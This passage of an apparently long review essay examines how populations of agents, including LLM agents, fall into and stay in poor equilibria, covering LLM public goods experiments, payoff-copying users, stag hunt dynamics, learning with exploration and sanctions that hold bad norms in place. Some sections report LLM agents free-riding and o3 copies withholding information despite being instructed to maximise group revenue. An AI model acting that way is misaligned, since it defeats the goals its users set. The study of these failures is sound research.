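| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 1.20 | 1.96 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 0.82 | 1.58 |
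| 4 o1 | – | 1.20 |

A user gains 0.38 by switching from GPT-4o to o1, whatever the other three users choose. But if all four switch, each ends up 0.76 worse off.

The repeated game is harder to judge, because partners react. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played alongside o1, and o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, average cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%. o1 earns more than its partners, but that doesn't settle whether a user should switch to it. If the switch leads the partners to cut their contributions enough, the user could earn more than they do and still earn less than before. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning ultimately lowers earnings "even at the individual level". If that is true of the user who switches, there is no dilemma, because the user does better by staying with the more cooperative model.

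Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each round, every agent decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute and whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Rewarding another agent cost 1 token and gave that agent 1, while punishing another agent cost 1 token and took 3 from that agent. Each agent would have earned 52 tokens per round if all had cooperated fully, and 40 if all had free-ridden.

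| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The first four are ordinary models, and on average they contributed and earned more than the reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become free-riders. That fits o1-mini, whose contributions fell to nothing over the rounds, but not o3-mini, which contributed more and earned less the more effort it put into reasoning. A likely reason for the lower earnings is punishment, which destroys 4 tokens each time. At low effort o3-mini gave about one punishment for every five rewards,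 and at high effort it gave nearly as many punishments as rewards. The high-effort and o1-preview figures each come from a single run, so they could easily change with more data.

Apart from o1-mini's decline and Li and Shirado's mixed groups, these results compare separate populations. They show that some groups of reasoning models earn less than groups of other models, but not that a population that does well then deteriorates as its members improve.

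### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Tests on newer models do not support a general rule. In the broadest, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted it better than size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive generations of Google's Flash models. In OpenAI's Mini models it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

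Two of Affonso's tests nearly isolate the effect of reasoning, because they compare a model with its own "thinking" version. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. These differences are much smaller than the one Li and Shirado found between GPT-4o and o1.

The models also differed in how they handled a known last round. By the backward argument in the previous section, players who know that a game has ten rounds should defect in all of them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, so it seems to have applied the argument to the last round but not to earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

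Affonso's comparison of small and large models needs some caution. The nine frontier models faced only scripted opponents, and only once per combination, whereas the smaller ones also played one another, so part of the gap may come from the different opponents. Cooperation rates also don't show how much each player earned.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, held the opponents constant. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. How much these reasoning models cooperated depended mainly on the partner's reputation and on its strategy, which was either generous or extortionate. An extortionate partner cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking more for itself. Some models kept cooperating even in the last round, while others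 systematically defected there. That is a long way from the unconditional free-riding that theory predicts for a game with a known end. *SODE* (2026) points the same way: reasoning models cooperated more when their group contained agents who kept cooperating regardless, and when the prompt described the interaction as a long one. A model like this can do well in one population and badly in another, so its score in a single setting says little about its disposition.

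Some apparent cooperation isn't a response to incentives. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game where six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, everyone risked losing their savings in a catastrophe whose probability the players knew. The group does best to contribute nothing when that probability is below one half and exactly 120 when it is above, for instance with 20 units from each player. Four of the five models contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and any contribution was wasted. Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its zero-risk contribution from about 20 units to almost nothing when the prompt used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered.

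Three of these models could usually identify which option paid more on average when Huynh and colleagues asked them separately. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. Strong risk aversion might explain this when there is some risk, but not when there is none. A group of such models can therefore reach a good outcome through a habit of splitting the cost, but the same habit can make it pay for protection it doesn't need.

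Groups can also do badly when no member gains from withholding information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. Each copy could share a piece without penalty and still keep it, and was instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a perfect team, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. The correlation between general capability and group performance was only 0.16 across eight models, which are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

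Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out what went wrong. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%, which suggests that the group failed because its members held information back. The test doesn't isolate answering completely, because automating the requests also seems to have changed how o3-mini behaved. That model answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs, yet its result fell from 50% to 17% once software made the requests.

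These agents gave up group revenue without raising their own. The previous section's theory doesn't explain this, because it assumes that agents harm one another when each gains by it. A poor collective result is therefore weak evidence of a social dilemma unless someone has checked that the agents gained from their actions.

### When users copy whoever earns more

A population of AI agents can change even if no model does, because users can switch models or instructions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 such users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They first asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write "collective" and "selfish" strategies for three games. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a program, so thousands of games could run without further calls to the model.

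All three games last 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, contributions double in value and the group shares them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, a player can give up 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group does so.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. An intensive harvester takes twice as much as a restrained one, and a single round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys the stock for good.

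In each generation, users play in randomly formed groups. Each user then looks at one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^−(difference in payoff)),

with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A user copies someone with the same payoff half the time, and copies the most successful possible user with a probability of at most 73%. Even a much poorer user gets copied at least 27% of the time. The pull towards higher payoffs is thus fairly gentle, but it acts over 2,000 generations. Occasional random changes keep every option in play.

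Willis and colleagues ran each combination 100 times and measured welfare over the last 100 generations, with 0% as the worst total the game allows and 100% as the best:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

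The 23% for collective risk is about the level of universal defection, since welfare in a group of 64 is 24% if nobody contributes. The lowest possible total in that game is even lower, and occurs when the group misses the threshold by one contributor, so that nearly half the players have contributed for nothing.

In the public goods game, 4% means that a user earns about 1.04 per round on average, compared with 2 if everyone contributed. A free-rider in a typical group gets about 1.08, so free-riders are also much worse off than they would be under full cooperation. These figures compare the final state with the best and worst possible ones, so they don't show how far the population has fallen.

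Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance variation. With only four members, some groups happen to consist entirely of collective users, and these do so well that others copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64. But larger groups also have worse incentives in these games. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss therefore almost doubles, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of group composition.

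Huynh and colleagues also studied selection by payoff and found, in apparent contrast, that more agents helped. But they enlarged only the population and kept each group at six members. When the whole population is a single group, its members share one pool and one risk of catastrophe, so those who contribute less always do better than the rest. Selection then favoured Qwen3-235B, which tends to skip its last payment. At a catastrophe risk of 90%, groups under this kind of selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were picked at random.

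With a population of 30, agents can also compare themselves with members of other groups, so a model that makes its own group fail can decline while one whose groups succeed spreads. At moderate and high risk, selection now favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes almost exactly its fair share. This change appeared as soon as the population had seven or eight members, but disappeared under weak selection or when some of the competing models were removed. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in both populations.

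The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups within a fixed population of 512, which makes each member's effect on its own group smaller. Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six and enlarged the population, which exposes each group to competition from others. In a real deployment, the outcome depends on how many agents share a resource and whose results their users can see. Willis and colleagues add that their users decide what to copy by payoff alone, with no brand loyalty or cost of switching, that players are anonymous, and that the strategies never change once written. They present the results as an indication of risk rather than a forecast.

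### Scarce capacity and a well-informed coin

Johnson concluded from his experiments with seven small language models that more sophisticated populations do worse when the resource is scarce and better when it is plentiful. He compared five versions of the population at capacities from one to six. In the simplest, each agent flips a weighted coin to decide whether to use the resource. In the others, each agent relies on a language model's forecast of demand, and the more elaborate versions add different models, reinforcement learning and the formation of groups. When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least. Above that point, the most elaborate populations hardly overloaded it. The crossover came at roughly the same ratio of capacity to agents in populations of 7, 11 and 15.

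The coin-flippers had an advantage, however, because Johnson set their probability of trying to the capacity divided by the number of agents, and the agents in the other versions don't know either number. Under the binomial distribution, seven agents who each try one time in seven overload a resource with a capacity of one in 26% of rounds. With the probability set the same way for each capacity up to six, the figure stays between 26% and 36%.

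Coin-flippers who didn't know the capacity and used a fair coin would overload a capacity of one in 94% of rounds and a capacity of six in fewer than 1%. The most elaborate population overloaded them in about 91% of rounds and close to none, respectively. Johnson also notes that demand in this population stays around three or four when capacity grows, which is about what seven fair coins produce. So much of the crossover may come from agents trying about half the time whatever the capacity, and not from their sophistication as such.

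The two most elaborate versions differ only in whether the agents can form groups, so his comparison of them is better controlled. At a capacity of two, groups reduced overloads by 12 percentage points because they kept all seven agents from acting as one herd. When capacity was ample, groups made overloads slightly more common.

The agents' own scores reverse the ranking at the lowest capacity. An agent that holds back in a round without an overload loses a point. With a capacity of one, the well-informed coin-flippers therefore win only 23% of the time, while the agents in the most elaborate population who followed their forecasts won 84%. Even if there were just three such agents and the other four never won, the average across all seven would be 36%. The scores don't count the harm that overloads do to people who need the resource to work, such as the patients in Johnson's example of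 hospital devices that share a wireless channel.

### Longer memories and a better view of others

More information about the past can also lower everyone's payoff. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models in four games, with copies of the same model playing one another. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, up to 500 rounds. They varied how many earlier rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or more.

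In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it had access to two past rounds and 21% when it had access to 80. Such a decline leaves both players worse off. In a trust game, where one player gains by relying on another to return a favour, the cooperation rate of Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 51% to under 10%, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Many of the affected models also defected when they had no access to past rounds, so their cooperation first rose with memory and then fell.

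Neyman's machines in the previous section needed memory to count the rounds up to a known last one. These games have no known last round, so the decline in cooperation must have a different cause. Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, and much of the cooperation returned, so the decline came mainly from what the record contained rather than its length. An occasional defection leads to retaliation, which stays visible for many rounds when the history is long and prompts further retaliation. Asking the models to decide without writing out their reasoning often reduced the decline.

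Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in a public goods game. After this training, the model cooperated between 15 and 79 percentage points more in all four games with 80 rounds visible. This fits their view that the models had stopped looking ahead. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead, as they partly concede.

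Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied what agents could see of one another. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played six games of 20 rounds. By default each agent knew its own history and a one-line summary of the group's last result. The experimenters then added links through which one agent could see another's past actions, from no links up to all 90 possible ones. They measured total welfare, with later rounds counting slightly less:

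| Game | Welfare with no links | Welfare with all links |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a better option | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 (no significant trend) |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 125 |

In the first three games, what attracts one agent is broadly good for the group, and more information helped or made no clear difference. In the last three, more information did harm. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to agents imitating the others they can see, which spreads whatever behaviour is already common. In the crowded bar, where an agent benefits from going out only if fewer than seven of the ten agents go, they found that agents instead tended to avoid what they saw others doing, but attendance still became harder to coordinate.

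Without links, the agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round on average, which earned each of them about 72 under the payoffs of the public goods game. With all links, contributions fell to about 6, and at that level even an agent that gave nothing would earn only about 49. So free-riders in the fully informed population may have earned more than their neighbours, but they earned less than the average agent in the uninformed one.

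The decline was uneven. In the threshold game, where the group earns a large reward only once its total contributions pass a hidden threshold, welfare fell at first, almost recovered with 70 links, and was lowest with all 90. Seeing what others do helps agents pass the threshold together, but it also lets them copy those who contribute less.

Ilami and Heydari tested only one small model, and they adjusted the payoffs in trial runs until information could make a difference. They also used only six games, three of each type, so even a perfect separation between the types can only just reach the usual level of statistical significance. The result is good evidence that the effect of transparency can change sign with the game, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect would be in other populations.

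In a further test, they kept the number of links constant and changed who could see whom. In the three games where information did harm, the worst arrangement was always two tight clusters with a narrow bridge between them. Welfare was 13% to 33% lower than in the best arrangement. Their preferred explanation is that agents in each cluster copied one another's bad habits and saw too little of the rest of the population to correct them.

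## How a population settles in the worse stable state and stays there

Most of the experiments in the previous section measured how badly a group did, not whether it could recover. The stag hunt shows how a population can do badly and be unable to recover through agents changing strategy one at a time. With the payoffs from the Background, each agent gets 3 when everyone hunts stag and 1.5 when everyone hunts hare. Stag is the better choice only while more than 60% of the population hunts it.

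Suppose 65% of agents hunt stag. Stag hunters then average 1.95 and hare hunters 1.825, so agents keep switching to stag, and the population heads for the state in which everyone gets 3. But before it gets far, a false rumour that stags have become scarce scares six agents in every hundred into hunting hare. Now 59% hunt stag, and they average 1.77, while hare hunters average slightly more, 1.795. Agents therefore switch to hare until everyone hunts it and gets 1.5, half of what they would have had without the rumour.

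The share of stag hunters falls slowly at first, because the two payoffs are almost equal near the 60% threshold. Under the replicator dynamics, the share takes 2.6 units of time to fall from 59% to 55%, then only 4.3 more to reach 10%. Someone who saw only the start of the decline could easily mistake it for noise. Refuting the rumour helps only if it brings enough frightened agents back to stag hunting to raise the share above 60% again.

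Once everyone hunts hare, a lone stag hunter gets 0 instead of 1.5. A group that switches to stag together has reason to stay with it only if it makes up more than 60% of the population. If 30% switch, they average 0.9, while those who still hunt hare earn 1.65 because they now sometimes meet a stag hunter. If 50% switch, they average 1.5, the same as before. Between 50% and 60%, they earn more than they did when everyone hunted hare, but each would earn still more by going back.

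### Counting mistakes

If agents always made the better choice given what the others were doing, a population at all-hare would stay there forever. But agents make mistakes and experiment, and newcomers who don't know the custom replace them. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) analysed a finite population in which more successful behaviour spreads but random "mutations" can occur in any period. They found that these mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria to expect in the long run.

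An example with ten agents shows why. In each round, everyone adopts whichever behaviour earned more on average in the previous round, and then each agent independently does the opposite by mistake with a probability of 5%. If everyone starts by hunting stag, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch the population to hare. Each of the six remaining stag hunters has only five other stag hunters among nine possible partners and averages 1.67, while the hare hunters average 1.83. If everyone starts by hunting hare, switching to stag takes seven mistakes, because six would again leave six stag hunters and four hare hunters. With seven, stag hunters average 2 and hare hunters 1.89.

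The average waiting time is one divided by the probability of getting that many mistakes or more in a single round, which comes from the binomial distribution:

| Agents | Mistakes needed to leave all-stag | Average wait | Mistakes needed to leave all-hare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 970 rounds | 7 | 12 million rounds |
| 100 | 40 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ rounds | 61 | 1.8 × 10⁵² rounds |

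The ten agents therefore move back and forth between the two states, but spend about 99.99% of their time at all-hare. Rarer mistakes make the imbalance worse. If agents err only 1% of the time, the population leaves all-stag after about 500,000 rounds on average and all-hare after about 860 billion. Leaving all-hare takes three more mistakes, so halving the mistake rate makes the ratio between the two waiting times about eight times larger. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the share of time at all-hare approaches 100%. Economists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there stays above zero in this limit. In a symmetric game with two actions and a reasonably large population, the stochastically stable state is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

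This favours the safer state, which isn't always the worse one. If a lone stag hunter caught something worth 1 instead of nothing, the border would be at one third, and leaving all-stag would take more mistakes than leaving all-hare, so the population would spend most of its time in the better state.

### How long is the long run?

The result that everyone hunts hare in the long run is much less informative for 100 agents than it looks, because the long run is too far away. If each round lasts a second, ten agents leave all-stag after about 16 minutes and all-hare after about 141 days. A hundred agents leave all-stag after about 5 × 10¹⁷ years, tens of millions of times the age of the universe. In practice, such a population stays wherever it first settles. To explain why it is at all-hare, one has to look at how it got there, for instance through a shock like the rumour.

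One assumption behind these waits is that everyone corrects their mistakes at once, so the mistakes have to coincide in a single round. If agents instead revise one at a time, in random order, mistakes can accumulate before anyone corrects them. With ten agents and a 5% mistake rate, the population then leaves all-stag after about 310 rounds' worth of revisions and all-hare after about 1.9 million. These waits are three to six times shorter, but with 100 agents even the shorter one is still more than 10²³ rounds.

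The assumption that mistakes are equally common in both states matters more, because without it the favoured state can change. Agents may well experiment more when they are doing badly. If the ten agents err 1% of the time at all-stag and 10% of the time at all-hare, they leave all-stag after about 500,000 rounds and all-hare after about 110,000. They now spend 82% of their time in the better state. So the argument from rare mistakes needs a theory of why agents make them, as well as a count of how many it takes to leave each state.

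### Neighbours and small samples

The extremely long waits for 100 agents also depend on everyone being able to meet everyone, which means a few dissenters hardly affect anyone's average. The waits can be much shorter if agents deal only with a few neighbours.

The population switches from stag to hare much faster if the 100 agents are arranged in a ring and each plays only with its two neighbours. An agent with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour averages 1.5 by hunting stag and 1.75 by hunting hare. So if two adjacent agents in an all-stag ring switch to hare by mistake, each has a hare-hunting neighbour and keeps hunting hare. The agents on either side of the pair switch in the next round, then the agents next to those, and so on. At a mistake rate of 5%, at least one adjacent pair makes this mistake in about 21% of rounds, so the first such pair appears after about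 five rounds. Hare then spreads around the whole ring in at most about 50 more rounds, ignoring further mistakes. The same change took 1.6 × 10²⁵ rounds in the well-mixed population.

The ring speeds up only the move from all-stag to all-hare. An agent does better hunting stag only when both its neighbours hunt stag, so a single remaining hare hunter converts the agents on both sides of it. All 100 agents would have to err in the same round to move the population from all-hare to all-stag, so the better state is even harder to reach than before.

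Agents without fixed neighbours can also react to small numbers of others. Suppose each agent looks at two randomly chosen others and hunts stag only if both do, since one out of two is below 60%. If a share x hunts stag, the share in the next round is x². A population that starts at 95% falls to 90%, 81%, 66%, 44%, 19% and 4% over six rounds, whether it has a thousand members or a million. If each agent samples three others instead, two stag hunters are enough, because two out of three is more than 60%, and the border moves to 50%. The same population then rises from 95% to 99% in one round. Limited information can therefore speed up the collapse or protect the better state, and which it does can depend on a detail as minor as how 60% of the sample rounds to a whole number of agents.

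### Fifteen people and the lowest effort

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested something close to a stag hunt with many hunters. Their subjects, undergraduates at Texas A&M University, played in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player got 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. After each round, the players learned only what the lowest effort had been. (In a few sessions they saw everyone's choices, which seems to have made little difference.) Some of the payoffs were:

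| Own effort | Lowest effort in the group: 7 | Lowest: 4 | Lowest: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Every state in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and the best one, with everyone at 7, pays nearly twice as much as the worst. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that the players' efforts were widely scattered at first and then quickly moved towards the lowest, 1. Within ten rounds, 72% of players were choosing 1, and it was the most common choice in every group.

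The experimenters then made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did, which suggests that the subjects understood the game well enough. When the cost returned, the groups collapsed again, faster than the first time, with 84% of subjects choosing an effort of 1 within five rounds. They had just seen one another choose high efforts, but the 4% who had not chosen 7 would average 0.6 people in each group of 15, and one person is enough to lower the minimum for the whole group.

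The same subjects did much better when each played with one fixed partner for the same payoffs, with 90% reaching the highest effort within seven rounds. A rough calculation using only efforts 7 and 1 shows why group size matters so much. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70. Choosing 7 therefore pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. A single partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, but in a group of 15, each of the other 14 has to be more than 95% likely to do so, if they choose independently.

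Size can't be the whole explanation, because efforts showed no clear trend when partners changed every round. A player with a fixed partner has a reason to make a high effort now, to encourage the partner to do the same later, as in the repeated games discussed in the Background.

These groups didn't necessarily get poorer as their effort fell. Once the lowest effort in a group is 1, a player who drops from 7 to 1 earns 70 cents instead of 10, without reducing anyone else's earnings. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a group settles in a bad equilibrium than of how welfare falls. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) also count only seven independent observations behind the conclusion that large groups are very unlikely to reach the best equilibrium. Crawford reports similar results from other experimenters and has little doubt that the pattern can be replicated, although later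 laboratory results on two-player stag hunts have been more mixed.

A companion experiment by the same team is closer to the population of 100 that stays where it starts. Groups of nine played for payoffs that depended on the median effort instead of the minimum, so one or two players choosing low effort could no longer bring down everyone's payoff. Apart from three minor exceptions, every group converged completely within five or ten rounds, and the median that happened to come up in its first round determined where it settled. If the median is 4, a player who matches it gets $1.00 and a player who goes to 7 alone gets $0.55, even though all nine would get $1.30 if they all chose 7. Groups playing under the minimum rule had ended up at the lowest effort wherever they started.

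### When a learner's partner explores

Learning algorithms sometimes deliberately try actions that seem worse, because an agent that never explores can't find out whether something else has become better. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that this exploration destroys cooperation among learners. In their two-player stag hunt, players who hunt stag together get 5 each, a player who hunts hare always gets 2, and one who hunts stag alone loses 5, so stag is the better choice if the partner hunts it more than 70% of the time. A partner who explores will sometimes hunt hare. The learner can't distinguish this from a lasting change in the partner's strategy, so it hunts stag less often itself. They say that once its own probability of hunting stag is below 70%, it collapses irreversibly to hare.

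This is partly right, because two learners who both hunt stag less than 70% of the time each make hare the better choice for the other, and so drive each other's stag hunting down further. The account is weaker on how they fall below 70%. Ganguly and colleagues state the collapse without proof, and in their formula the learner's probability of hunting stag sinks towards 70% but never crosses it. On average, exploration pushes a learner towards hare only if there is a lot of it. If a partner otherwise always hunts stag, it would have to pick at random in more than 60% of rounds before hare became the better reply. With less exploration, it would take an unlucky run of rounds to push the learner below 70%, and the chance of that depends partly on how strongly the learner reacts to recent experience.

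Their own tests don't show an irreversible collapse of ordinary learners either. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely when it has brought more reward than expected. These agents ended up hunting stag about 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the test. In another test, learners with no special attitude to risk still hunted stag more than 90% of the time when 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise. The partner in the PPO tests was a program that drew a new random strategy at every step, not a second learner. If those draws favoured neither stag nor hare, as the description suggests, the partner hunted stag half the time on average. Hunting stag then brings an average reward of 0 and hunting hare brings 2, so a learner that kept hunting stag was making a mistake that lowered its reward, and it's hard to count that as successful cooperation.

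The paper also claims that caution makes things worse, and this claim holds up better. Stag is the riskier choice, so an agent that penalises variable payoffs needs to be more confident that its partner will hunt stag before it does so itself. Caution has the same effect in the stag hunt at the start of this section. If agents value each choice at its average payoff minus a fifth of its standard deviation, the border rises from 60% to about 69%. The population with 65% stag hunters, which was heading for a payoff of 3 each, would now end up with everyone hunting hare, even without a rumour.

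Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 900 learning agents on a grid, each playing with its four neighbours. All the agents used and trained one neural network, whose only input was the latest actions of an agent and its neighbours. The agents explored a lot at first and less as training went on. After 95,000 steps, Weng and Lee switched learning off and measured cooperation for another 5,000. The more the agents had explored early in training, the less they cooperated at the end. Training showed no swings or runaway estimates, so a developer who checked only whether learning had converged would have seen nothing wrong.

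Weng and Lee's game is a prisoner's dilemma, however, not a stag hunt. Each agent gets 1 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. With the payoffs they used most often, a defector gets 0.25 more than a cooperator whatever the neighbour does, so agents can end up defecting without being stuck. It is harder to explain why they cooperated so much after training with little exploration, though repeated play with the same neighbours may be part of the reason. Weng and Lee are right that fixed payoffs can't explain why the outcome varies with exploration, but this doesn't mean the uncooperative outcome is a trap. They never resumed training to see whether the agents would recover.

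It is also unclear how strongly the agents came to prefer defecting. The more they had explored, the closer the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting became, until the two were almost equal. Under this experiment's selection rule, an agent with equal estimates for two actions picks each half the time. Part of the decline in cooperation could therefore be a drift towards choosing at random, rather than a learned preference for defecting.

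When the network also received signals about how far training had progressed and how much the agents were currently exploring, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. This is some evidence for Weng and Lee's explanation that the network couldn't distinguish a neighbour's early exploration from its lasting behaviour. Their other test, which split the agents into ten groups with separate networks, is harder to interpret. The outcome became less sensitive to heavy exploration, but these agents cooperated so little to begin with that Weng and Lee had to lower their threshold for a collapse from 55% cooperation to 15%.

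### Bad equilibria that don't hold anyone

Not every bad equilibrium can trap a population, because some are unstable. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows this for standard examples of how much delay selfish routing can cause. When the number of drivers is finite and each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of the number of cars on it, total delay in the worst equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total. In the standard examples that reach this limit, the bad equilibrium is unstable. Under the learning processes the paper considers, almost no starting state leads to it, and in one example with three drivers, the process moves away from it from every nearby state.

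The reason is that theorists want these examples to have the largest loss possible at an equilibrium, so they adjust the delays until each driver is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff of a lone stag hunter from 0 to 1.5 creates the same indifference. All-hare is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone, and it still pays half as much as all-stag. But stag now pays more than hare as soon as anyone else hunts it, so a single stag hunter is enough to start the population moving towards all-stag. At a payoff of 1.4, a lone stag hunter loses a little, and all-hare has a basin again, but a small one that ends where 9% of the population hunts stag.

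With the original payoffs, an agent that switches from hare to stag alone loses its whole payoff of 1.5, and 60% of starting points lead to all-hare. The instability result doesn't apply to an equilibrium like this, and Piliouras and colleagues say that equilibria in which every agent strictly loses by switching normally do attract learners. The result also doesn't apply to the eighteen drivers on the new link, because each would lose by going back alone. But Piliouras and colleagues' argument does show that a bad state being an equilibrium doesn't mean learners will get stuck in it. One also has to check what a lone deviator loses and how large the basin is.

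They also describe the reverse case, in which the only equilibrium is good and learners do badly anyway. For example, drivers might choose between two identical roads, where the delay on each equals the share of drivers using it. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly, and each has a delay of one half. But if they all start on one road and react strongly to their last delay, they all switch to the empty road, find it just as crowded, and switch back, with a delay of 1 every time. If the delay is instead proportional to the p-th power of the share, this switching makes it 2ᵖ times the equilibrium delay, or 16 times for the fourth power. Any one driver could do better by staying put while the others switch, so this pattern is not an equilibrium.

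## Sanctions and hidden opinions that hold a bad norm in place

A lone stag hunter among hare hunters goes hungry, but nobody pressures him to switch back. People who drop a custom often also face ridicule, fines or expulsion. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) note the usual distinction between conventions, which can persist through coordination alone, and norms, which are reinforced by social regulation or the threat of sanctions.

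Some once-useful norms become harmful when the environment changes. Gelfand, Nunn and Gavrilets (2024) discuss these "cultural mismatches" in their review of research on norms. A mismatch can explain why a norm started to do harm, but not why people still enforce it.

### A useless ritual and ten enforcers

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, gives the best-known explanation of how sanctions can hold a bad norm in place. In a simplified version of their argument, ten agents have a ritual that lowers each agent's payoff by 2 per round and benefits nobody. Any agent can punish another, which lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3.

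If everyone punishes those who skip the ritual, an agent who skips it saves 2 and loses 27, so performing it is better. But punishing also lowers an agent's payoff, so an agent who performs the ritual and leaves the punishing to others does better than one who does both. Henrich and Boyd (2001) raise this problem for cooperation in general, noting that punishers provide a public good that cooperators who don't punish can exploit. If punishers become rare as a result, skipping the ritual becomes safe.

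Boyd and Richerson's solution is a strategy they call moralistic. Moralistic agents punish anyone who skips the ritual and anyone who fails to punish when they should. Failing to punish a non-punisher is also an offence, so there is no need for a separate rule at each level. The table shows what an agent pays per round if some of the other nine are moralistic, and the rest skip the ritual and punish nobody:

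| Moralistic agents among the other nine | Cost of being moralistic | Cost of performing the ritual without punishing | Cost of skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 27 |

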